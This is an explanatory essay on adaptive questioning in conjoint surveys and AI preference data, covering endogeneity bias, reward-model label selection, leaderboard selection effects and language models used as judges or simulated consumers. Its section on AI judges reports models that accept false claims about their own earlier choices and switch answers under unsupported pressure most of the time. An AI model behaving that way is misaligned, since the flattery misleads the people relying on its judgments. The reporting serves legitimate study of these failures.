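In a reply, Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that the analyst can ignore how the survey chose its questions once the answers are in. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data reveal about the part-worths is in the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under each possible set of part-worths. For an adaptive survey it is

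$$P(\text{data} \mid \beta) = \prod_t Q(x_t \mid \text{earlier questions and answers}) \; P(a_t \mid x_t, \beta)$$

where *β* is the set of part-worths, *x* is a question and *a* is the answer. *Q* is the chance that the survey asks that question next. It depends on the part-worths only through answers that are already in the data, so it is the same number for every *β* and doesn't affect which *β* fits best.

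The battery example shows how this can be true even though the estimates are too high on average. Suppose an analyst sees the answers 3 and 1, and knows that the first error was either +2 or −2. The battery must then be worth either 2 or 6. The survey would have asked about the camera next in both cases, so the choice of question isn't evidence for either value, and 4, the midpoint, is a reasonable estimate. Both papers' calculations are correct. Hauser and Toubia hold the true values fixed and average over the errors people might make, while Liu and colleagues hold the answers fixed and work out which true values could have produced them.

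Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) explain in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* that estimates of this kind can be biased but still consistent, meaning they approach the truth as the data grow. Suppose 1,000 people share the values 2 and 1. Averaging separate estimates for each person still gives 3 and 2, but fitting one set of part-worths to all the answers together gives 2 and 1, because the errors in the first answers cancel out.

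That works because the people share the same values. Now suppose half of them value the battery at 3 and the camera at 1, the other half do the reverse, and nobody makes errors. Each feature is worth 2 on average. But the second question is always about the feature the person values less, so everyone answers 1.

| What the analyst does | Average value of the battery | Average value of the camera |
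|---|---|---|
| Uses only the second answers | 1 | 1 |
| Uses all the answers but assumes that everyone has the same tastes | 1 | 1 |
| Uses all the answers and lets tastes differ | 2 | 2 |

Hauser and Toubia found the same kind of error in a simulation where people's tastes varied. Fitting one set of part-worths to everybody gave values 41% too low.

Danaf and colleagues extended the reply from ratings to choices. Choosing questions from earlier answers is harmless if the survey begins with questions that don't depend on the person, the analyst keeps every answer that guided a later question, and the model correctly describes how people choose. They point out that Hauser and Toubia's simulation left out the importance ratings that the program uses to pick its pairs. This probably doesn't fully explain the bias. The technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint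 Analysis* describes another simulation that used the program's own estimation method, which appears to include those ratings. Values that should have averaged 50 still came out about 4 too high. Consistency means that estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, so it doesn't rule out bias when one person gives only 20 answers.

Keeping every answer can also be difficult. In *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models*, Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva note that a recommendation service may be unable to use each customer's entire history. It is somewhat reassuring that in the 2020 paper's simulations, the bias from a missing starting point shrank as each person made more choices.

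### Narrowing down what someone wants

Polyhedral designs apply adaptive questioning to choices. Suppose a phone company knows only that the better battery is worth between $0 and $400 to someone. It can offer the battery for $200, then for $100 or $300 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to a width of $12.50.

With several attributes, the part-worths that fit a person's answers form a many-sided shape, or polyhedron, and each choice cuts a piece off it. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) describes software that looks for a question that would cut the shape roughly in half across its longest direction, where the uncertainty is greatest. The paper calls this aim choice balance, because each option should be about equally likely to be chosen, given what the analyst knows so far. A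 question whose answer the analyst can't predict can still be easy for the respondent. Someone who values the battery at $310 will readily pay $200 for it.

The method handles mistakes poorly. If this person refuses the first offer by accident, the software rules out any value above $200 for the battery. Even if they accept every later offer, the estimate can approach $200 but never pass it. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, fixed this by assuming that each answer might be wrong. If answers are right 80% of the time, the refusal leaves a 20% chance that the battery is worth more than $200, and accepting the next offer, at $100, raises that chance to 29%.

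The original method had improved accuracy in simulations only when people made few errors. The revised way of choosing questions did at least as well in all 16 conditions that Toubia, Hauser and Garcia simulated, and significantly better in nine. They also tested the methods on 2,255 wine consumers and described the results as promising. When they estimated the part-worths, they kept the screening answers that had guided the choice of questions, citing Liu and colleagues' argument.

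Hauser and Toubia had already checked polyhedral choice questions for bias. They found that errors in the part-worths did not differ significantly from those with fixed questions, whether the true values were large or small, and concluded that adaptive choice questions don't appear to be biased. This matters for AI because most preference labels are choices. But Hauser and Toubia tested only one algorithm, and Danaf and colleagues list other adaptive choice surveys in which researchers found bias, especially when tastes varied.

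### Adaptive questions with real consequences

Adaptive questions may predict behaviour better even if they make the part-worths somewhat less accurate. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) tested this together with incentive alignment. In its adaptive survey, respondents first put together their ideal product, then say which of several similar products they would consider buying. They then choose between the products they would consider in a knockout tournament.

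In an online experiment about food processors, the researchers compared adaptive and ordinary surveys, with and without real consequences. They then used each person's answers to predict three further choices, each among six to ten products. One of these choices also let people buy nothing. Everyone had a 1-in-30 chance of winning a food processor, and these three choices could determine which one. Random guessing would have predicted about 14% of the choices correctly.

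| | Hypothetical | Incentive-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey | 22.5% | 32.4% |
| Adaptive survey | 37.6% | 45.7% |

The adaptive survey improved predictions by about 13 to 15 percentage points, and giving choices real consequences improved them by 8 to 10, with no sign that either made the other less useful. These results give little support to the finding, in the summary of Schramm's meta-analysis, that such incentives help more in adaptive questionnaires. In another experiment, on pizza menus, the adaptive survey with incentives predicted correctly 49% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary survey with incentives.

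These are large gains, but they don't all come from choosing questions well. The adaptive survey also took longer, changed format several times and was more enjoyable for respondents, and the researchers think the variety prevented boredom. A better hit rate doesn't rule out endogeneity bias, because a survey can overstate every part-worth by 15% and still put the products in the right order. A company that wants to know which product people will pick should probably accept the risk of bias, but one that wants to set a price should check the dollar values against some fixed questions.

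### Choosing which responses annotators compare

Active learning can work much like utility balance. A developer trains a reward model on a first batch of labels, then sends annotators the pairs of responses whose predicted scores are closest. Since annotators choose a response instead of rating the difference, the argument that close pairs are more informative also applies here.

The warning about identical phones also applies to AI preference data. A reward model gives each of two nearly identical responses about a 50% chance of being preferred, so an algorithm that selects only for uncertainty may pick many pairs that differ by a few words. Labels on those pairs would teach the model very little. A developer should prefer pairs with several large differences that seem to offset each other, such as an accurate but confusing answer and a clear one with a small mistake.

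Annotators are also more likely to use shortcuts on close pairs, because they may judge by length when they see no clear winner. Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing those on obvious ones, so active selection would collect more labels on the pairs where a bias shared by annotators does the most harm.

In AI preference data, the choice of pairs usually depends less on the tastes of the person judging them than it does in a conjoint survey, because each annotator's labels affect the pairs that everyone sees. An exception is when a conversation continues from the reply the annotator preferred. Someone who likes short answers will then tend to see more of them, and compare them mainly with each other. If the developer keeps only the last comparison in each conversation, the dataset omits the earlier choices that led to it, and most of its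 comparisons between short answers come from people who like short answers.

### When the scoring model is wrong

Developers can usually keep all their labels, which meets one of the conditions for ignoring how they chose the pairs. The condition that the model must be correct is harder to meet. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that with unlimited data, fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to choosing the scores *r* that minimise

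$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} f_{\text{pair}} \; D\big(\text{true share},\ \text{share predicted by } r\big)$$

where *f* is how often annotators compared a pair and *D* measures the gap between the share who really prefer one response and the share the model predicts. If some set of scores matches every share exactly, all the gaps can be zero, and it doesn't matter which pairs the developer asked about most. If no set of scores matches them all, the model has to compromise, and it fits the common pairs best.

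The five people from the discussion of majority voting show how much this can matter. Two of them rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Everyone prefers red to green, and 60% prefer blue to either of the others. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three shares. The table sets blue's score at zero and varies how often people compare red with green.

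| Red–green labels per 100 labels on each other pair | Red's score | Blue's score | Green's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0 | −1.24 |
| 33 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 10 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.58 |

An active-learning algorithm would soon stop asking about red and green, because everyone gives the same answer. That alone moves red from first to second, though nobody's preferences have changed. Here the change happens to favour the colour most people like best, but with other preferences, dropping a unanimous pair can put an option on top that everyone considers worse than one of its rivals.

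A larger neural network wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still give each response a single score. The size of the effect in real preference data is unclear. A developer could measure it by training one reward model on actively chosen pairs and another on random pairs, then comparing how they rank the same new responses.

A developer can also correct for the selection by giving more weight to labels on pairs that the algorithm rarely picks. In the last row, counting each red–green label ten times would restore the scores in the first row. This correction works only if every kind of pair has some chance of being selected, and it makes the results noisier because a few labels carry a lot of weight. The developer must also decide which mix of pairs the scores should reflect, since the pairs that are easiest to learn from may not be the ones on which users most need the model to be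 right.

Choosing only hard pairs can make the scores less accurate even when the model is correct. In a simulation with 16 items, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* varied how good the losing items were. When they were nearly all very good or nearly all very bad, the comparisons linked the items poorly, and accuracy was reliably lower when the links were poor. Similarly, if strong teams play only strong teams and weak teams play only weak ones, the results don't show how far apart the two groups are.

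### Fresh comparisons from a model in training

A developer who never uses active learning may still be choosing questions based on earlier answers. When a developer collects labels in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, earlier annotators' choices help train the models that write the responses later annotators compare.

The laptop-bag survey went back to features that seemed less valuable, but training does the opposite and makes the model produce more of what seems good. If a style of answer scores too high by chance, the model uses it more often, annotators see more of it, and their new labels correct the mistake. The model stops using a style that scores too low by chance, so annotators no longer see it and can't correct its score.

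Suppose two styles each have a true value of 1, and the first round estimates each at 0 or 2 with equal probability. The model adopts whichever style has the higher estimate, and each later round measures the adopted style exactly. If one style is first estimated at 2 and the other at 0, the first estimate falls to 1, but the second stays at 0 because that style is never measured again. Across all possible first-round estimates, the final estimates average about 0.63.

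Real training is less extreme, because the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps some variety in the responses. Developers can also add responses from older or different models, so that annotators keep comparing styles the current model rarely uses. Keeping the early labels helps too, although a mistake in a small first batch will persist until someone collects new labels on the same style.

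The changing mix of responses also affects a reward model that gives each response a single score, if those scores can't match all the labels. As a developer adds rounds, the fit gives more weight to the kinds of response that recent models write. The developer often wants this, since the reward model has to score those kinds of response next. But an old response's score can then change even if annotators would judge it exactly as before, so a difference in scores between two versions of the reward model doesn't show that people's preferences have shifted.

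### Which models meet on a leaderboard

The same problem arises in leaderboards of AI models. Red came first in the top row of the colour table only because it beat green every time. Similarly, a site that stopped pairing a strong model with a weak one, to avoid wasting votes, could lower the strong model's rank even if people voted the same way as before. If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes correctly, uneven pairing would affect only the precision of the scores.

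*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), as quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), reports that Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The paper's main concern is that this gave the proprietary models' companies more data from the site, which they could use to tune their models to its voters. Uneven pairing could also change the ranking directly, by an amount that depends on how badly the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model.

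The paper is best known for finding a different winner's curse. Arena let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, which comes from chess, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

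Part of such a gain is luck. Suppose a company submits ten identical versions and each gets 1,000 votes. The random error in each score is about 11 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 17 points too high on average. Luck alone would produce a gain of 100 points only if each version had about 30 votes, so most of the simulated gain probably reflects differences between the versions. A version that is better on Arena may still not be better elsewhere. The paper also reports an experiment on the real site, which found that a company can gain from submitting several private versions even when they are identical or nearly so.

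This error comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores, so it would occur even if Arena chose every pair at random. The likelihood argument doesn't help readers of the leaderboard, because they can't see the scores the company withheld. If Arena published all ten scores, readers would know the winner was the best of ten and could discount its lead.

Developers can make the same mistake when they use a reward model to pick the best of several responses. If ten responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner will seem about 0.8 better than average. Making the training pairs more random wouldn't remove this overestimate. The developer needs people who had no part in the selection to judge the winning response, just as a leaderboard needs fresh votes on a version after the company has chosen it.

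## When a language model makes the choice

A language model can answer the same forced choices as a person. Developers use models as judges, market researchers use them to simulate consumers in conjoint studies, and safety researchers give a model forced choices to find out what the model itself prefers.

These uses need different tests. A judge's labels should match those of the people it stands in for, and a simulated consumer should pick what real consumers pick. A model's own preferences have no outside record, so researchers can only check whether its answers are consistent with each other and with its behavior.

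### Telling a judge that it picked the other response

Wu's human participants rarely objected when Wu swapped their chosen response for the one they had rejected. Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared two responses from HH-RLHF and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

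The models had an easier task than the human participants, because their first answer was still in the conversation and they didn't have to remember it.

To find out whether models relied on their own written reasons, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that was only a label. Four of the fifteen models accepted the error significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six caught it almost every time in both versions. Wu writes in the abstract that detection relies on shallow text matching, but the results fit that explanation for only a minority of the models tested.

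Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu told the model, without misstating its choice, that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, across thirteen models (a coding error affected the other two). Switching isn't always wrong, since a user's opinion is some evidence of what users like. But Wu gave no reasons and always argued for the response the model had rejected, so a judge that switches this often is mostly repeating the last opinion it was given. This matters little if a developer asks for each label only once, but it matters more if several judges discuss a pair or someone questions the labels that look wrong.

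### Position and length

AI judges show two of the biases that market researchers have found in people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, its share fell to 57%.

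They then showed each pair in both orders. Under forced choice, judges picked the same position both times, and so contradicted themselves, on 24% to 53% of pairs. The table shows two of the judges, with the article placed either before or after the summaries:

| | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Same summary in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article before | 52% | 1% | 47% |
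| DeepSeek-V3.1, article after | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini, article before | 15% | 12% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini, article after | 8% | 40% | 51% |
| Tossing a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the first row, DeepSeek contradicted itself about as often as random choices would, but its contradictions nearly always favoured the first summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and assume it will stay the same when the prompt changes.

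Position bias can be much smaller in other tasks. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses at a time, and a response's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger position bias among humans than among AI agents when both chose from a list.

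Asking a model the same question twice won't reveal whether its choice depends on the order of the options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from political science studies. JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated a question exactly, but reversing the order of the statements changed the winner in almost 9% of pairs.

A developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results, or can estimate the bias directly. *DIAL* (2026) adds an order effect *b* for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

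$$P(A \succ B \mid A \text{ shown first}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + b)$$

Here *s* is a response's score for that judge, and *b* is positive if the judge favours whichever response comes first. Suppose A's score is 0.3 higher than B's, which would give A a 57% chance of winning if order had no effect, but *b* is 3. A then wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 6% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 51%, which removes the advantage of coming first but also hides most of A's lead. Fitting *b* recovers the 57%, as long as the order varies enough to separate the effect of order from the quality of the responses.

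Letting judges declare a tie did not reliably help. In Zarei and colleagues' ordinary comparisons, adding an "Equal" option increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order but not in the other. The best results came when judges assessed one criterion at a time, wrote an analysis first, and could answer "Equal". Disagreement was then 44% to 65% lower than when they judged one criterion at a time without the analysis or the "Equal" option. But judges called more than half of the pairs equal in both orders, and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. Without human judgments, there is no way to tell whether the summaries they called equal were equally good.

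### Wording and long conversations

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between hotel rooms on a traveller's behalf. They fitted a logit model to 240 choices and compared the implied values with those from a survey of people about a hotel in Hong Kong. The values below are in Hong Kong dollars a night:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
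|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models overvalued the club, which also had the longest description. When the researchers cut the part about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's valuation fell from 1,874 to 864. They take this as a sign that sellers could sway a model by describing a feature at length. That may be true, but the cut also removed information, and a person who didn't know breakfast was included might pay less too. A fairer test would lengthen the description without adding benefits.

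Some of the smaller models tested always picked the first room, whatever it offered. Describing the traveller could also make the results meaningless. When told that the company was paying for a business trip, Gemini appeared to value club access at HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The calculation divides by the weight Gemini gave to price, which was close to zero. Ordinary conjoint analysis has the same weakness.

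Whether models show anything like fatigue depends partly on how a developer runs them. A model that judges each pair in a new conversation carries nothing over from the previous pair. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini forced choices after long stretches of unrelated software code, and the models' preferences hardly changed. This suggests that the models weren't easily distracted, but it doesn't show what happens after hundreds of judgments in a row.

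Earlier choices in the conversation could have more influence than unrelated text. When Reusens and colleagues included three past choices in which the traveller had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access rose to between 6 and 10 times its original level. An assistant should learn from its user's history, but a judge that works through a batch in a single conversation also sees its own past picks and might start copying them. A developer could check for this by giving the judge the same pairs in new conversations and at the end of a long batch.

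### Digital twins made from reviews

A language model simulating a consumer is supposed to answer as that consumer would. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which tests whether models can replace people in conjoint experiments, tells the model to simulate a particular respondent and not to express an AI's opinion.

In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built "digital twins" of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. For each question, the software searched up to 1,000 of the person's posts for relevant passages and gave them to a language model, which answered for that person. To test the twins, they found 163 reviews in which a user had compared two versions of a feature and named a favourite. They gave each twin only what the user had written before that review.

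The twins named the same favourite 87.73% of the time, according to the paper. That corresponds to 143 correct answers, but the count given in the paper is 149, which would be 91.4%. Either figure is far above the 50% expected from guessing, but always naming the more popular version would also beat 50%, perhaps by a lot. The questions were also easier than a conjoint task, since each involved one feature and no trade-off. Someone who has complained about one type of screen for years will predictably prefer the other, but that preference doesn't show how much resolution they would give up for it.

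The twins then made 3,200 choices between monitors that differed in five features, not including price. Type of screen came out as the most important feature, with 32.9% of the total importance, followed by resolution with 29.2%. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the twins' choices directly with the actual users' choices.

The results also suggest that the twins favored one side regardless of the monitor shown there. The standard errors imply that the researchers coded the features symmetrically. If so, the fitted model's constant should be near zero for twins that ignored position, but it is 0.795. A constant of that size would mean the twins picked one side 69% of the time when two monitors were equally attractive.

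Xuan and colleagues tried three question formats and recommend pairwise comparison, where the twins followed instructions best and answered most consistently. Ranking many products at once produced long prompts and less consistent answers. Choices among several products were also less consistent, and the twins undervalued some features. The paper gives no figures for these differences, and consistency does not show which format comes closest to real consumers.

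The format can also change the values a model gives. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models and asked for dollar values in two ways. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both cost $250, it should also answer that the first could cost $100 more before the person became indifferent between them. The researchers found large disagreements between the two kinds of answer for flights, apartments and hotels. They compared averages over repeated answers, so more repetition wouldn't have removed them. A travel agent using these models could recommend a different flight depending on how it asked the question.

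### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Simulated answers can't simply replace human ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT's estimates of willingness to pay were often inaccurate. Some even had the wrong sign, which made people seem to want a worse feature. Training the model on human conjoint data from the same product category corrected the sign and made the estimates roughly match the human values.

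Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, show that mixing simulated answers with real ones can make estimates less accurate. They started with 50 real answers about COVID-19 vaccines and added simulated ones. The estimates remained far from the true values, and with most models the error grew as they added more simulated answers. Adding more real answers steadily reduced the error.

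Their solution is to collect answers from both people and the model for a small set of questions and learn how the two are related. Suppose the model picks the phone with the better battery in 700 of 1,000 new questions and the cheaper phone in the other 300. In the small set, people chose the better battery 60% of the time when the model did, and 20% of the time when the model picked the cheaper phone. The analyst therefore counts each of the 700 answers as 0.6 of a vote for the battery and each of the 300 as 0.2. That gives the battery 480 votes, or 48%, instead of the model's 70%. The actual method also accounts for the products' features, because a model may be more accurate about some products than others.

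With this correction, the simulated answers reduced the number of human answers needed in the vaccine study by 24.9% to 79.8%, depending on the model and prompt. The method also did well in a second study, on sports cars. The method can be useful even when a model is often wrong, as long as its errors follow a pattern. The analyst still needs people from the right market, and the pattern of errors may not hold for a new kind of product.

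People's inconsistency limits how accurate any twin or reward model can appear. At the error rate estimated for the political conjoint surveys, even a perfect twin would match about 87% of people's recorded choices. Researchers should ask people some questions twice before deciding a twin's score is poor.

### Asking a model what it prefers

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to study what models themselves value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They normally asked each question ten times and also reversed the options, then combined the answers into a probability. They used an adaptive procedure to choose which pairs to ask about next.

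They then fitted a random utility model with normal errors instead of McFadden's Gumbel errors:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the fitted model predicts choices that the researchers left out, a single set of utilities describes the answers well.

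The utility model predicted choices better for larger language models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, with a rate below 1% in the largest. The utilities implied some disturbing trade-offs. In GPT-4o's, one life in Japan was worth about as much as ten in the United States. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the language, phrasing or option labels changed, so one oddly worded prompt is unlikely to have produced them.

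### Whether "always A" means indifference

Some answers depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o chose option A, the one listed first, in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking A indicates indifference when a model is forced to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

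The objection is that an ordinary position bias would produce the same results. Suppose a model values the car at $3,000 and treats being listed as option A as worth an extra $1,500. It will answer A in both orders for any sum between $1,500 and $4,500, even though it would rather have $4,000 than the car. Averaging the two orders records all of these choices as indifference. Averaging would improve the predictions whether the position effect came from indifference or bias, so the better fit doesn't show which one caused it.

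There seems to be no direct published reply, but Zarei and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence. If a judge picks the same position after the summaries are swapped because it is indifferent, it should call the pair equal when allowed to. GPT-5-mini partly did so. With the article first, it made these contradictory choices on 27.1% of pairs under forced choice and on 12.8% when "Equal" was available. With the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on one of 1,200 pairs, and its contradictions rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The summaries in contradictory pairs were also barely more alike than those in other pairs, although similar summaries can still differ in quality.

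Indifference therefore probably explains some but not all position-driven answers. These judges were comparing summaries, so the proportions could differ for lives or money. Researchers who measure a model's preferences could report how many pairs it decided by position, instead of counting them all as 50–50 splits. They could also ask about the car in steps of $250 and then offer a tie, to see whether the model chooses the tie across the same range.

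### Whether preferred outcomes work as rewards

Consistent choices don't show that a model will act to get what it chose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in much the same way, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then entered a supposed competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models, which weren't told this, judged pairs of entries in both orders.

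| Difference between the prompts | Entry compared | Share it won |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred outcome or a less preferred one | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to make an effort or none | Added instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there may be a small effect, but it would be far smaller than the effect of asking for effort. Larger differences in utility didn't help either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we shouldn't assume preferences measured through choices motivate a model in other settings.

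The models may not have believed in the sponsor. That can't explain everything, because they did worse work when a similar pretence involved harmful outcomes. But they may have learned to avoid helping with harm without caring about good outcomes in the same way. The result also concerns only effort, and preferences can affect behaviour in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

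### Consequences for a respondent that buys nothing

An AI judge's label can meet one of Carson and Groves's two conditions for a consequential question, since it may affect how another model is trained. The judge may or may not care about the result, which is the other condition, but a developer doesn't need to know. The closest thing a judge has to an incentive is its training, which rewarded some answers more than others. If it was rewarded for agreeing with annotators who compared code without running it, the judge may have learned to prefer tidy code that fails, and offering it a bonus wouldn't correct that.

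A digital twin picks up hypothetical bias from its data when it imitates people who exaggerated what they would pay. Making the twin's choices binding wouldn't remove the bias, because it has no money of its own to spend. The real choices have to come from people. For example, researchers could apply Wang, Zhang and Zhang's correction with a small group who must buy one of the products they pick, so that the twins estimate what people do with their money instead of what they say in surveys.

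Researchers can give a model's choices real consequences by carrying them out. They could ask a model which of two tasks it would rather do and then assign the one it picked, or let it direct an actual donation. If the model chose differently when it could verify that its choice would take effect, that would be evidence that its answers to hypothetical questions, which nobody acts on, were misleading. If it chose the same way, researchers still wouldn't know whether the outcome mattered to it, because a model that had only learned which answer to give would also choose the same way in both cases.
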